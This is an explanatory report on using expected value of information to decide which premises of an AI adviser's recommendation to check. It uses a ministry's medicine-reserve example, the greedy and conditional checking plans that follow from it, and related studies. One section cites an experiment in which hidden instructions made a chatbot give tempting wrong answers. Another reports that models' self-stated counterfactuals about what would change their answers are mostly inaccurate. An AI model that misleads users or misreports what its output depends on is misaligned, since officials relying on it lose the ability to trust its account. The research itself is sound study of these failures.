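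Felli and Hazen (1998), in *Sensitivity Analysis and the Expected Value of Perfect Information*, object that probability-based sensitivity measures reflect only how likely the decision is to change. The resulting change in payoff is often small, so these measures can greatly overstate how sensitive a decision is. Felli and Hazen reanalyzed three published medical problems using probability-based measures, measures based on entropy (a mathematical measure of uncertainty) and the expected value of perfect information (EVPI). They recommend EVPI because it combines the probability of a different decision with the benefit of making it.

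The medicine reserve shows how large the overstatement can be. Rejecting the recommendation without further evidence would give up an expected gain of 60, whereas the possible errors cause a loss of only 35 on average. Yet a minister who heard that the recommendation had a 52.5% chance of being wrong might well reject it.

#### Treating throat cancer

*A Bayesian Approach to Sensitivity Analysis*, a follow-up by Felli and Hazen (1999), applied the argument to a 1987 decision analysis in which Plante and colleagues compared treatments for cancer of the pyriform sinus, part of the lower throat. The best option was surgery followed by radiation, which gave patients an expected 108 additional *quality-adjusted weeks* of survival, where a week in poor health counts as less than a full week.

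Plante and colleagues varied their inputs one or two at a time. They judged the choice quite sensitive to how much the combined treatment improved disease-free survival compared with surgery alone, and somewhat sensitive to deaths from surgery, disease-free survival after surgery, and quality of life after surgery and after radiation.

Felli and Hazen turned the ranges and comments in the original paper into probability distributions and estimated the information values by simulation:

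| What the doctors would learn | Value, as a share of the 108 weeks |
|---|---|
| All the uncertain inputs | 5.62% (about 6.1 weeks) |
| Disease-free survival after radiation, and quality of life after radiation | 3.29% |
| Disease-free survival after radiation, and deaths from surgery | 2.95% |
| Any one of the five inputs that Plante and colleagues judged sensitive | less than 1.2% |

Each of the five inputs that had looked important was worth less than 1.3 weeks. The most valuable single input was disease-free survival after radiation, which Plante and colleagues had not flagged.

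The low values of the five flagged inputs directly support Felli and Hazen's argument. The missed input is weaker evidence against the older method, because it isn't among the inputs that Plante and colleagues reportedly varied. A one-way analysis that included it might have flagged it. The mistake was in choosing which inputs to test, and a ministry can avoid this by testing every input on its list.

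Felli and Hazen also had to supply the distributions themselves, and they assumed that the inputs were independent. They were cautious about what the percentages meant and let the decision-maker judge how large a value is significant. Someone choosing checks can use a more practical standard: whether the value exceeds the cost of the check.

### Computing EVPPI for larger models

The ministry's formula is simple enough to work out by hand. A model of a whole supply chain may have dozens of inputs, each with a continuous range of values, and no formula for the averages, so the analyst has to estimate them by simulation.

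The direct way to estimate the value of learning p is *nested simulation*. The computer draws a possible value of p and holds it fixed while it draws many values of the other inputs and runs the model for each. It then averages each option's net benefit and records the highest average. It repeats this for many values of p and averages the recorded averages. The EVPPI is this final average minus the expected net benefit of choosing now.

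With 1,000 draws in each loop, this requires a million model runs for each input. If a run takes one second, each input takes more than 11 days.

Mark Strong and Jeremy Oakley's method for one input takes less computation because it uses a single set of runs. It sorts the runs by that input, cuts the sorted list into groups and averages the net benefit of each option within each group. Runs in the same group have nearly the same value of p, so their average approximates the inner loop of a nested simulation. Heath and colleagues explain that the number of groups is difficult to choose. The estimate is close to zero with very few groups and approaches the EVPI with very many, because a group that contains only one run reveals the values of all the inputs in that run.

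In 2014 Strong, Oakley and Alan Brennan published a method that replaces the groups with *regression*, which fits a curve through scattered points:

1. Draw many sets of input values and calculate the net benefit of each option for every set.
2. For each option, plot the net benefit against p and fit a smooth curve. The other inputs scatter the points above and below the curve, which estimates the average net benefit at each value of p.
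3. For every set, read off the height of each option's curve and keep the highest.
4. Average these highest values.
5. Subtract the highest of the options' overall average heights, which is the value of choosing now.

For the medicine reserve, the curve for buying would pass through −60 at p = 0.10 and +180 at p = 0.50, the same averages as in the hand calculation. The curve for not buying would be flat at zero.

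Regression doesn't require the inputs to be independent, and it can value a group of inputs together. Heath and colleagues compared the available methods on two health models and concluded that regression was the best choice for accuracy, speed and ease of use. Regression is harder with large groups of inputs, because one common kind of curve needs too many coefficients and the usual alternative slows down as the number of runs grows.

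Analysts don't have to program these calculations themselves. *SAVI* (2014), a web tool from the University of Sheffield, takes three spreadsheet files containing the inputs, costs and effects from each run of a model, and calculates the EVPI and the EVPPI of single inputs or groups. Calculations for single inputs take seconds. SAVI doesn't need the model itself, so a ministry could ask a supplier for its simulation results and value the checks even if the supplier kept the model secret. But the ministry would be relying on the supplier's distributions, which are as open to doubt as the recommendation.

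Analysts can take a similar shortcut for imperfect studies. *Computing expected value of partial sample information* (2015) describes a method that uses a linear approximation to estimate a study's value from one set of runs.

### Objections to the method

#### The probabilities may be wrong

An information value is only as reliable as the probabilities used to calculate it. According to *Computing expected value of partial sample information*, a fundamental assumption of the whole approach is that the analyst has accurately specified every source of prior uncertainty. This condition is hard to meet for a ministry that is checking a briefing because it doubts the numbers. If the adviser also supplied the probabilities, an error in them could lead officials to choose the wrong check.

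The best response is to recalculate with other probabilities. The value of checking the price is 320 times the chance that the price is 500, as long as buying remains the best option. The check is worth 3.2 at a 1% chance and 32 at a 10% chance, so an official can't rely much on the figure of 16. The ranking is more stable, because learning the chance of a shortage stays more valuable than learning the price unless the chance of the high price exceeds one in six. Reading the contract costs almost nothing, so it is worth doing even at a 1% chance.

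The value of checking p also depends on how likely each of its possible values is. If there is a 25% chance that p is 0.50, buying and not buying both have an expected net benefit of 0, and learning p is worth 45. If that chance is 75%, buying has an expected net benefit of 120, and learning p is worth only 15. Checking p is therefore most valuable when the options have similar expected net benefits but would differ widely once p is known.

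Other close decisions need no checks, because the options are nearly equal whatever the inputs turn out to be. *Sensitivity Analysis Methods for Decision Models*, a review of ten techniques, judged that all existing methods had flaws in identifying and understanding close calls. A ministry facing a close call should look at both the average net benefit and how much it varies.

#### Another option changes the values

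Suppose the ministry adds the manufacturer's offer to hold a stock, and treats its fee of 60 and the 55% of the loss it prevents as certain. The offer replaces buying as the best choice. If p is 0.10, accepting the offer is a mistake that costs 5. If p is 0.50, accepting it gains 215. The EVPPI of p is therefore 0.5 × 5 = 2.5, down from 30. The price of the reserve is no longer worth checking, because even at 100 the reserve would be worse than the offer.

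An incomplete list of options can make a check look far more valuable than it is. It can also make a check look less valuable than it is, because a missing option might be the best choice only at some values of an input that doesn't affect the choice among the listed options.

Raiffa and Schlaifer accept this dependence. In their view, every analysis begins with a "purely intuitive selection" of the courses of action that seem worth considering, and formal methods can compare only those. This is a fair account of the method's limits, but it means the ministry should look for options before it calculates what to check. Discovering the manufacturer's offer raises the expected net benefit from 60 to 105, a gain of 45, while perfect knowledge of all four original inputs was worth only 35.

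Sometimes there are no options to list, as when an agency publishes a forecast that many organisations will use for different decisions. For such cases, Borgonovo, Hazen and colleagues (2018), in *Value of Information, Scoring Rules and Probabilistic Sensitivity Analysis*, suggest treating the choice of forecast as the decision and a *scoring rule*, which grades forecasts against what happens, as the payoff. The value of a check then depends on the purpose of the forecast. In their example, a forecaster predicts the time until a critical event, which depends on two uncertain factors. The second factor is 19% more important than the first under a rule that suits a forecast of the average time, but about 11% less important under a rule that suits a forecast of the full range of possible times.

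#### The formula may be wrong

Perfect information about p, L, r and C can't reveal that the formula leaves something out, such as the medicine's shelf life.

Once somebody notices the gap, the ministry can add the doubt to the analysis as another input. Suppose officials think there is a 10% chance that the medicine will expire too soon to prevent any of the loss. The expected net benefit of buying falls to 0.9 × 180 − 120 = 42. Learning that the medicine will expire too soon would save the ministry the price of 120, so asking the manufacturer is worth 0.10 × 120 = 12, four times the original value of checking the share of the loss prevented.

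A wrong assumption about how the inputs are related can be just as misleading. Suppose the fragile supply chains that make shortages likely also make them costly, so that p is 0.50 whenever L is 1,200, and 0.10 whenever L is 800. The net benefit of buying is then +240 in the first case and −72 in the second, an average of +84. Learning L before deciding would save 72 half the time, so the EVPPI of L is 36, although it was 0 when the inputs were independent. Officials who relied on the earlier figure would have ignored records of past losses that they could have used to judge whether shortages were likely.

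This approach works only for flaws that someone has thought of, and it can't put a value on looking for the others.

#### The decision-maker may ignore the finding

The formulas apply only if the ministry will choose the best option after every result. It may not do so if the minister has already promised the reserve in public. If she would act on a finding that p is 0.10 only half the time, the value of learning p falls from 30 to 15. The value is zero if she would never act on the finding or if it arrives after the ministry has signed the contract.

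Before commissioning a study, officials can deal with this by asking her what she would do if it found that shortages were unlikely. She might still buy because a reserve would reassure the public, and the calculation should include that benefit. If she values it at 70, buying has a net benefit of +10 even when p is 0.10, and the study of p really is worth nothing. But if she can give no reason for buying anyway, studying shortages won't solve the problem.

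#### The choice happens only once

An expected value is an average, which a ministry that makes a decision only once will never experience. Boncompte Pons and Guerrero Manzano make this point with a standard textbook problem. A company owns land that has a one-in-four chance of containing oil. It can sell the land for $90,000, or drill at a cost of $100,000 and make a profit of $700,000 if it finds oil.

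Drilling has an expected value of $100,000, slightly better than selling. With perfect information, the company would drill only if there were oil and sell otherwise, for an average of $242,500. The EVPI is the difference, $142,500. Boncompte Pons and Guerrero Manzano doubt that any manager would pay this much for a survey, since drilling costs $100,000 and reveals whether there is oil. They propose a limit of $90,000, the price of the land, so that the company could cover the survey's cost even if the land were dry.

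But the comparison with the cost of drilling leaves out the sale. A company that drills dry land loses $100,000 and the chance to sell the land for $90,000. If it instead pays $142,500 for a perfect survey and then sells the dry land, it loses only $52,500. The expensive survey is therefore the safer choice if the land is dry, though it reduces the company's profit if there is oil.

The lower limit still makes sense for a company that can't afford any loss. A more general solution is to replace money with *utilities*, numbers that reflect how much each outcome matters to the decision-maker. Raiffa and Schlaifer's own formula uses utilities. A ministry that could not absorb a loss of 320 would count it as worse than 320 losses of one, so reading the contract would be worth more.

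### Hubbard's claim about what organisations measure

*The Value of Information in War* credits the decision analyst Douglas Hubbard with popularising Howard's theory. In his book *How to Measure Anything*, Hubbard argues that organisations tend to put the most effort into measuring the inputs with the lowest information value. He calls this the *measurement inversion*.

The claim is plausible because people measure what they know how to measure. An accounts department may estimate a project's cost to the nearest thousand while nobody investigates whether customers will use the result.

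Hubbard's evidence comes from business cases he analysed as a consultant, many of them about investments in information technology. Organisations that hire a consultant for a difficult decision may not be typical. Hubbard also built the models, helped set the probabilities and drew the conclusion himself, so an independent study would be much more convincing.

Another problem with inferring an inversion from such cases is that measuring an input reduces the uncertainty about it, and therefore its remaining information value. Suppose the ministry first reads the contract and confirms that the price is 100. A consultant who arrives the next day will find that the ministry has spent its time on an input whose information value is now zero and has done nothing about the chance of a shortage. This looks like an inversion, even though reading the contract was a good decision at the time.

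Felli and Hazen's cancer example offers some independent support, since the original analysts flagged inputs with low information values and did not flag the one with the highest. But the example covers only one published model, and it shows which inputs researchers considered important, not where anyone spent money on measurement. A proper test would involve calculating the information values before an organisation began its checks, recording how much it spent on each input, and comparing the two across a broad sample of decisions.

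## Spending a limited checking budget

The chance of a shortage has the highest information value of the ministry's four inputs, but the ministry shouldn't necessarily check it first. A check takes time and its result may be wrong, and checking another input first may make this one irrelevant.

Suppose that half a day of calls to suppliers settles the price for certain. The only way to investigate the chance of a shortage is the supply-chain study, which takes ten days and is right 80% of the time. In millions of euros:

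| Check | Days | Value if always right | Actual value | Actual value per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calls about the price | 0.5 | 16 | 16 | 32 |
| Study of the chance of a shortage | 10 | 30 | 6 | 0.6 |

The study's errors alone put the price at the top of the ranking, and the difference in time puts it far ahead. Even a flawless study would yield only 3 a day.

Ranking checks by value per day is sensible, but it can mislead when one check would use most of the budget. Suppose the ministry has exactly ten days, the study is flawless, and a half-day test would settle the share of the loss prevented. The test is worth 3, or 6 a day, so it ranks above the study. But if the ministry did the test first, it would have only nine and a half days left, could not finish the study, and would gain 3 instead of 30. To avoid this, officials can compare their plan with the single most valuable check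 that fits the budget.

A limit on staff time restricts which checks the ministry can make, whereas fees and delays reduce what it gains from them. *Optimal Value of Information in Graphical Models* (Krause and Guestrin, 2014) allows for both effects. Delay is easy to forget because it doesn't appear on an invoice. If the supplier would raise its price by more than 12 during the ten-day study, the ministry would do better to buy at once.

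### Why the calls come before the study

Before the calls, the study is worth 6 because a "low" report would lead the ministry not to buy. Once the ministry knows the price, the same report no longer matters:

| Price | Net benefit of buying after a "high" report | After a "low" report | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | +152 | +8 | Buy either way |
| 500 | −248 | −392 | Decline either way |

The study is therefore worth nothing after the calls, whichever price they reveal. Doing the study first doesn't help either, because the ministry then gains 6 from the study and 10 from the calls, the same total of 16 it would gain from the calls alone.

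The calls also change how accurate a study must be to have any value. If they confirm a price of 100, buying is attractive enough that it takes stronger evidence to stop the purchase, so the study must be more than 83% accurate, up from 75%. A 90% accurate study is worth 18 before the calls but only 8 after they confirm that price. Officials should therefore call before they write the consultant's contract.

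A cheap check should usually come first when its result could make an expensive one unnecessary. If the ministry will need the expensive check whatever the cheap one shows, and the expensive check is slow, it may be better to start it at once and do the cheap one in the meantime.

### Values that do not add up

The calls and the study show that the value of a check depends on what the ministry already knows. The same is true of perfect information about the four inputs. For each pair, this table compares the sum of the separate values with the value of learning both:

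| Inputs | Sum of separate values | Value together |
|---|---|---|
| p and C | 46 | 35 |
| p and r | 33 | 30 |
| p and L | 30 | 30 |
| C and r | 19 | 16 |
| C and L | 16 | 16 |
| L and r | 3 | 3.6 |

Checking both the price (C) and the share of the loss prevented (r) is worth no more than checking the price alone, because once the ministry knows the price, the share doesn't change the decision. If the price is 100, buying the reserve has an expected net benefit of +5 even when it prevents only 35% of the loss. If the price is 500, buying is a mistake even when the reserve prevents 66.25%. The low share reversed the choice only when the ministry assumed the average price of 120.

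*The loss and the share prevented* (L and r) are worth more together than separately. If the ministry learns only that the reserve prevents 35% of the loss, buying has an expected net benefit of −15, so it does not buy. If it also learns that a shortage would cost 1,200, buying has a net benefit of +6, so it buys. This combination has a probability of 0.1, so learning the loss as well adds 0.6 to the expected net benefit. An official who removed the loss from the list because its separate value was 0 would miss this gain.

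Knowing both the chance of a shortage (p) and the price (C) is worth 35, the full EVPI, because no possible value of the other premises would then change the ministry's choice.

*A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) defines the *marginal value* of a piece of information as the value it adds to what you already know. Two pieces of information are *complements* if they are worth more together than the sum of their separate values, and *substitutes* if they are worth less. The ministry's price and chance of a shortage are substitutes, while the loss and the share prevented are complements.

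The paper proves that a signal's marginal value can be any multiple of its separate value, from zero upwards. One of its examples is a very rare disease that doctors treat only when they are confident of the diagnosis. A doctor's observations and an AI system's analysis of past records may each provide too little confidence alone but enough together. A hospital that valued them separately would conclude that both were useless.

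### Picking the best check each time

Officials can plan their checks by choosing the most valuable one, then the one that adds the most value to those already chosen, and so on. Computer scientists call this a *greedy* method. It works well for the medicine reserve if every check gives a perfect answer and costs the same. Officials would first choose to check the chance of a shortage, which is worth 30, and then the price, which adds 5. Further checks would add nothing.

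According to Krause and Guestrin, the greedy method has no performance guarantee in general, but it has a strong one when checks have diminishing returns, a property called *submodularity*. Under this property, a check never adds more value to a larger set of checks than to a smaller set within it. When this holds and the ministry greedily chooses a fixed number of checks, it gets at least about 63% of the value of the best possible set of that size.

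However, Krause and Guestrin also prove that the value of information for a decision does not always have diminishing returns. They explain that people may need several observations before they are convinced to change their decision.

#### Two studies that are worthless separately

Suppose the calls have confirmed a price of 100. A single study that is 80% accurate is now worth nothing, because a "low" report still leaves buying with an expected net benefit of +8. But the ministry could commission two such studies from consultants whose errors are independent:

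1. The chance that both report "low" is 0.34.
2. After two "low" reports, the estimated chance of a shortage is about 0.12, and buying has an expected net benefit of −25.9.
3. The ministry then declines, which saves 25.9. After any other pair of reports, it buys as it would have done anyway.
4. The two studies are therefore worth 0.34 × 25.9, or about 8.8.

A ministry that chose studies greedily, one at a time, would find that a single study on its own was worth nothing and stop, giving up 8.8 million euros before subtracting the cost of the studies.

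The ministry can get the same value with less work by commissioning the second study only if the first result is "low". If the first result is "high", a "low" result from the second would only return the estimate to 0.30, where buying is still the better choice. This plan needs an average of 1.5 studies instead of two, or 15 days instead of 20. Krause and Guestrin call it a *conditional plan* because each choice of check depends on earlier results.

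All this depends on the consultants making independent errors. If both repeat the same government dataset, two "low" reports are worth no more than one, and the ministry should still buy. If officials mistake them for independent evidence, they will decline and lose an expected 8. This happens half the time, so the studies leave the ministry worse off by an average of 4, before their fees. Amin and colleagues call this mistake *correlation neglect* and show that it can make an informative AI recommendation harmful when the recipient doesn't realise that the AI has used the same evidence. Officials should therefore ask where a second opinion's data comes from before paying for it.

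#### Choosing as the results come in

Golovin and Krause (2010), in *Adaptive Submodularity*, extend the idea of diminishing returns to plans that respond to results. *Near-Optimal Bayesian Active Learning with Noisy Observations* (2010) explains that adaptive submodularity means the expected benefit of a further test can only fall as results accumulate. Golovin and Krause prove that when a problem has this property, a simple greedy method that takes each result into account is competitive with the best possible plan.

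The two studies don't satisfy this condition. At a price of 100, a study is worth nothing at first, but after one "low" report another study is worth 17.6.

The condition does hold when someone is looking for a single fault with tests that never err. Suppose that exactly one of 16 steps in the adviser's calculation is wrong, that each step is equally likely to be the wrong one, and that an official can test any group of steps at once. The greedy method tests half of the remaining steps each time and finds the error in four tests. *Near-Optimal Bayesian Active Learning with Noisy Observations* shows that the method's expected testing effort in such problems is at most ln(1/p_min) + 1 times the lowest possible, where p_min is the probability of the least likely explanation. With 16 equally likely explanations, that limit is about 3.8 times the lowest possible effort. The guarantee is loose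 here, because the greedy method's four tests are already the fewest possible.

The greedy method is therefore more reliable for locating a known error than for deciding whether to act on a recommendation.

#### Reducing uncertainty is a different goal

Officials could instead try to reduce their uncertainty about the inputs as much as possible. *A Utility-Theoretic Approach to Privacy in Online Services* (2014) notes that this reduction does have diminishing returns if particular observations are independent of one another. The greedy method would then come close to the largest possible reduction.

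But this would be the wrong goal for the ministry. Information theory measures uncertainty in *bits*, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. The chance of a shortage and the loss each have one bit of uncertainty, the share prevented has 0.72 bits and the price has 0.29. If it pursued this goal, the ministry would give the loss the same priority as the chance of a shortage, although learning the loss can't change the choice by itself. It would check the price last, although the calls are the best check available.

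#### Looking for pairs

Finding the best set of checks can be very hard. Krause and Guestrin give efficient methods for variables linked in a chain, such as a sensor's readings over time, but prove that the problem is intractable for networks that are only slightly more complicated.

A ministry with a short list of possible checks can have a computer evaluate every set of them. Ten checks form 1,023 sets, while thirty form more than a billion sets but only 435 pairs. Valuing all the pairs, along with a repeat of each imperfect study, would reveal both kinds of complement in the medicine example. It would still miss checks that are useful only in groups of three or more.

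### Screening a long list

All these methods require an estimate of what each check is worth. Officials with an 80-claim briefing may not have time to make 80 estimates, so they need a quick way to pick out the claims that the recommendation seems to depend on and that look open to doubt.

Lei You (2026), in *Epistemic Throughput*, models a cheap, unreliable screening of many items followed by an expensive check of a few. The model calculates how much uncertainty the checks can remove. Only some items are informative, and checking the others teaches the reader nothing about the question. The proportion of checks that land on informative items is at most about

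f + 0.59 × √(J × K / B)

where f is the proportion of all items that are informative, K is the number screened, B is the number checked, and J is how much the screening reveals about whether an item is informative, measured in bits.

Suppose four of the 80 claims are informative and officials can check five. If they choose at random, f is 0.05 and they can expect to find 0.25 informative claims. Suppose instead that they first read all the claims quickly, and that this supplies 0.01 bits per claim, about 3.5% of what perfect screening would supply. The formula gives an upper limit for f of 0.05 + 0.59 × √(0.01 × 80 / 5), or about 0.29. Officials could then expect to find up to 1.4 informative claims in five checks, more than five times as many as with random checks. Even poor screening can therefore be worthwhile when a full check takes far longer than a quick reading.

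Officials can get close to this limit only if the screening scores of a few claims stand out clearly from the rest. If the scores cluster together, screening more claims helps only a little. The model also measures the reduction in uncertainty rather than the value to the decision, so the ministry still has to screen for claims that could change its choice.

### When to stop

Krause and Guestrin observe that a test can cost more than its information is worth whatever the result, in which case it is time to stop testing. Since checks can be complements, the ministry should look at combinations before it decides that nothing is worth doing:

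1. Calculate the EVPI again, using everything learned so far. If it is less than the cost of the cheapest remaining check, stop.
2. Otherwise, find the check or plan of checks whose value exceeds its expected cost by the most, counting fees, staff time and delay. If there isn't one, stop.
3. Make the first check in that plan, then return to step 1.
4. On stopping, choose the option with the highest expected net benefit.

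At the start, the EVPI is 35 and the calls are clearly worthwhile. If the ministry learns from them that the price is 500, the EVPI falls to 0. Even with the most favourable values of the other inputs, the reserve would save an expected 397.5, which is less than its price, so the ministry should decline it and make no more checks. The ministry is still just as unsure about the chance of a shortage, but learning more about it could not change the decision.

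If the price is 100, the EVPI falls to 20, so no further programme of checks can be worth more than 20. The plan to commission one study, and a second if the first result is "low", is worth 8.8. If each study costs 2, including the delay, the plan's expected cost is 3 and the ministry should begin it. If each costs 6, the expected cost is 9, which is more than the plan is worth, so the ministry should buy the reserve without any study.

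Some other stopping rules are easier to follow but less useful. A team that stops after verifying 20 claims may not have checked the price, and one that continues until it feels confident may spend ten days studying shortages after learning that the price is 500. A fixed deadline is often unavoidable, but it makes the order of the checks more important because the team may not reach the last ones.

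EVPI is calculated only from the listed inputs and options, so if it is 0, any remaining time could go towards looking for ones that everyone has missed.

### How advice changes what people go on to check

An AI adviser's answer might make a study pointless, just as the ministry's calls can. Chen, Lin and Huang (2026) use a mathematical model in *Does AI Help or Harm?* to examine whether this can lead to worse decisions. In the model, a person receives advice, decides how much further information to pay for, and then acts. The person is perfectly rational and knows how reliable the advice is.

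In one example, a doctor must decide whether to treat a patient who could be in one of three conditions. Not treating always has a payoff of 0:

| Condition | Probability | Payoff from treating |
|---|---|---|
| Severe | 0.1 | +3 |
| Low-risk | 0.3 | +1 |
| Treatment would be harmful | 0.6 | −3 |

Without advice, the doctor orders some tests. The average payoff from the resulting treatment decisions is 0.364 and the tests cost 0.244, leaving 0.120.

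Now an AI system tells the doctor, with perfect accuracy, whether the patient's condition is severe. If it is, the doctor treats the patient. If not, treatment would harm two out of three patients and slightly benefit the rest. Testing to find those who would benefit is no longer worth the cost to the doctor, so the doctor orders no tests and treats nobody in this group. The average payoff from treatment falls by 17.6%, to 0.300, even though the AI's advice is always correct. The patients who lose out are those in the untreated group who would have benefited, some of whom the original tests would have found.

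Whether this counts as harm depends on who pays for the tests. Net of their cost, the result improves from 0.120 to 0.300, so a hospital that bears all the costs and benefits should welcome the advice. Chen and colleagues focus on the quality of the final decision because the decision-maker alone often bears the effort of checking. In the ministry, the official does the extra work while the public pays for a bad purchase, so the official may stop checking sooner than the public would want.

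The model produces a second problem, *attention dilution*. In this example, someone sorts cases into three important categories, worth 30 each when correctly identified, and one routine category worth 5. Advice that a case is probably routine draws attention away from distinguishing the important categories. The average payoff falls by about 0.6%, a much smaller effect than in the medical example.

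In this model, advice can't make the decision worse if there are only two possible states of the world, whatever the options and payoffs. Advice therefore couldn't harm the decision of a ministry that was unsure only whether the chance of a shortage was 0.10 or 0.50. With all four inputs uncertain, there are 16 possible states, and this is no longer guaranteed. Whenever some advice can do harm, advice can be made steadily more informative in a way that makes decisions worse before it makes them better.

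These results are theoretical, and the paper has no experiment showing how often such losses happen. They suggest that an organisation testing an AI adviser should record which checks people stop making, as well as how accurate the advice is. Chen and colleagues therefore recommend recording follow-up tests, searches and reviews of records.

### How people choose in practice

In experiments published in 1998, the psychologists Anthony Bastardi and Eldar Shafir found that people often waited for information that would not have changed their choice if they had known it from the start, and then tended to let it influence them. A minister who waits ten days for the supply-chain study might likewise cancel the purchase after a "low" report, even though the report doesn't justify cancelling at a price of 100. Asking the minister beforehand what she would do after each result helps guard against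 this too.

People can also accept an answer with too little scrutiny. For *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) ran three main experiments at the Wharton School and online, using reasoning puzzles with a tempting wrong answer. Participants could consult a chatbot based on GPT-4o, now an old model. Hidden instructions made it give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others, always with a short explanation.

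In the first experiment, which had 359 participants, those with access to the chatbot consulted it on just over half of the puzzles. When they consulted it and it was wrong, they followed its answer 79.8% of the time. Access to the chatbot also raised average confidence from 65% to 77%, although about half its answers were wrong.

The figure of 79.8% probably overstates the chatbot's influence, since some people would have chosen the tempting answer anyway. Accuracy is a better measure. People without the chatbot solved 45.8% of the puzzles. Those with access to it solved 71.0% when it was set to give correct answers and 31.5% when it was set to give wrong ones, including puzzles on which they did not consult it. Faulty advice therefore lowered accuracy by about 14 percentage points.

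A later experiment paid some participants 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and told them immediately whether they were right. These participants rejected the chatbot's wrong answers 42.3% of the time, compared with 20.0% for the other participants. They also followed its correct answers slightly more often, so they were better at telling good advice from bad. Because the experiment combined payment with feedback, it is unclear which mattered more. Officials rarely get such quick feedback, because a ministry may wait years to find out whether a reserve was needed.

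Shaw and Nave measured whether people followed advice, not which facts they checked. Their participants could test an answer by reworking the puzzle, whereas a ministry usually has to find evidence elsewhere. The results make it risky to assume that officials will notice a faulty premise on their own, but they don't show how officials would divide ten days among several checks.

#### The effect of limited effort

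*PA-User* (Zerhoudi, 2026) simulates users who have limited effort to spend on checking answers. Each user decides whether to accept, verify or discard an answer based on its trust in the source, the stakes and the effort it has left. The users verified 34.5% of the answers with the limit on effort and 70.2% without it. Removing the limit also lowered their *regret*, a measure of the harm from bad choices, by four percentage points.

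The simulation assumes how people respond to effort, so it can't be evidence that they respond this way. It does illustrate why the order of checks matters, because a simulated user with too little effort left accepts answers it would have preferred to verify. Officials who check a briefing from front to back could have the same problem if the price is on the last page.

In *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models*, Chandramouli and Gernand (2026) let 198 students and a set of AI models read information cards before choosing between a safe and a risky option. The students could open up to four cards, reading each before deciding whether to open another, and some opened none or only one. The models had to name their cards in advance and nearly always took as many as the rules allowed.

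This doesn't show that models are worse at stopping at the right point, because there was no penalty for choosing a card and the program repeated the prompt if a model named none. But a ministry that lets an AI system choose its own checks should tell it the cost of each one, and see whether it ever declines a check that fits the budget.

#### Testing whether flip values help

None of these experiments showed people which inputs a recommendation was sensitive to and then measured what they checked. An experiment could give officials the same briefing about a medicine reserve and also show half of them each input's flip value and plausible range. All the officials would have the same number of hours and a list of possible checks, with a realistic time for each. The researchers could record which checks the officials made, in what order, and when they stopped.

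The experiment should include some briefings with incorrect flip values. Officials who learn to rely on the display might check the price more often when it matters, but they might also stop looking for errors the display leaves out. To find out whether the display helps overall, the researchers would have to compare the expected net benefit of the officials' final choices rather than the number of errors they found.

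## Whether an AI can say what its recommendation depends on

An official can ask the adviser which facts would have changed its recommendation, which is quicker than working out flip values and information values. The answer will usually be plausible, but it covers only what would change the adviser's own output, and that is just one of the senses in which a recommendation can depend on a premise. The answer may also be false. Researchers can test it by making the change the adviser named and asking again.

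### Asking the adviser what would change its answer

A *self-generated counterfactual* is a model's own statement of what change in its input would have changed its answer, such as "If the chance of a shortage had been 10%, I would have recommended against buying." It is *valid* if the adviser does recommend against buying when someone enters 10% in a new conversation. It is *minimal* if no smaller change would have been enough. The official needs both properties. "If shortages never happened" is almost certainly valid, but it doesn't show how low the chance would have to be to change the recommendation.

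In *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025) tested seven models for both properties. The models had to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year from their age and education, whether a house cost more than $1.5 million from its size and layout, and whether a patient had heart disease from age, sex, blood pressure and cholesterol.

These tasks have so few possible inputs that the researchers could ask each model about all of them (1,920 for income). The answers showed the model's *decision boundary*, the line between inputs that produce one answer and inputs that produce the other, and so the smallest change that would flip each prediction. After each prediction, the researchers asked the model to alter the input so that it would have predicted the opposite. They then checked the model's answer to the altered input in a *fresh context*,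 a new conversation without the earlier prediction.

When the researchers asked only for a change that would flip the prediction, the models usually succeeded, with 97% of the altered inputs working on the income task. But they changed the inputs much more than necessary. OpenAI's o3 flipped its prediction every time on all three tasks, yet overshot the boundary by an average of 16% of the possible range for income, 42% for house prices and 50% for heart disease. When o3 had to turn a cheap house into an expensive one, 46% of its answers were the largest house in the data, with 10,000 square feet, five bedrooms, four bathrooms and four floors.

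When the researchers asked for the smallest change that would work, only 36% of the altered inputs flipped the income prediction. Most of the changes were now too small. Even the best result in any task was below a third:

| Model | Income | House prices | Heart disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 27B | 31.5% | 9.9% | 15.9% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 8.8% | 7.3% | 10.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 Qwen 32B | 3.9% | 11.6% | 19.0% |
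| DeepSeek-R1 Llama 70B | 4.2% | 13.2% | 17.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 20.7% | 9.5% | 9.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | 31.1% | 11.2% | 10.3% |
| o3 | 26.2% | 23.9% | 17.5% |

The percentages show how often each model found the smallest change that worked when asked for it.

Reporting a change too small to alter the recommendation is the more harmful error for a ministry. Suppose the adviser says it would have recommended against buying if the chance of a shortage had been 28% rather than 30%, but it would actually still recommend buying at 28%. Officials would think the recommendation was close to changing and might pay for a study to distinguish 28% from 30%.

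#### Why the models failed

Mayne and colleagues ruled out several explanations for the failures. Twenty different wordings of the request made little difference to Llama 3.3. An unstable boundary wasn't the cause, because 91% of that model's failed answers on the income task still failed under all 50 rewordings of the prediction question. Poor arithmetic couldn't explain the stronger models' failures, because o3 was right every time it was asked which of four altered houses was closest to the original.

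Another cause may be that the models don't try to predict their own responses. In 30 samples of the larger DeepSeek model's written reasoning, the researchers never found it explicitly trying to predict how it would respond to the altered input. It often referred to the boundary of some other model, which it could not inspect. Instructing it to predict its own answers step by step raised its success rate only from 21% to 23%. Mayne and colleagues point out that standard training doesn't reward a model for predicting what it would output in a separate conversation.

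A ministry's briefing has many more than four inputs, which should make the task harder. But the ministry has a formula, so a model can calculate the flip value of 0.20 for the chance of a shortage, and an official can check the arithmetic. That calculation describes the decision rather than the adviser's behavior, and the adviser might still recommend buying at 0.15.

#### The 2026 follow-up

All seven models now have successors. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues, September 2026) reported more encouraging results for ten models from the LLaMA-3 and Qwen-2.5 families. The models judged whether film reviews were positive and whether one sentence followed from another, then made small edits meant to reverse their own judgments.

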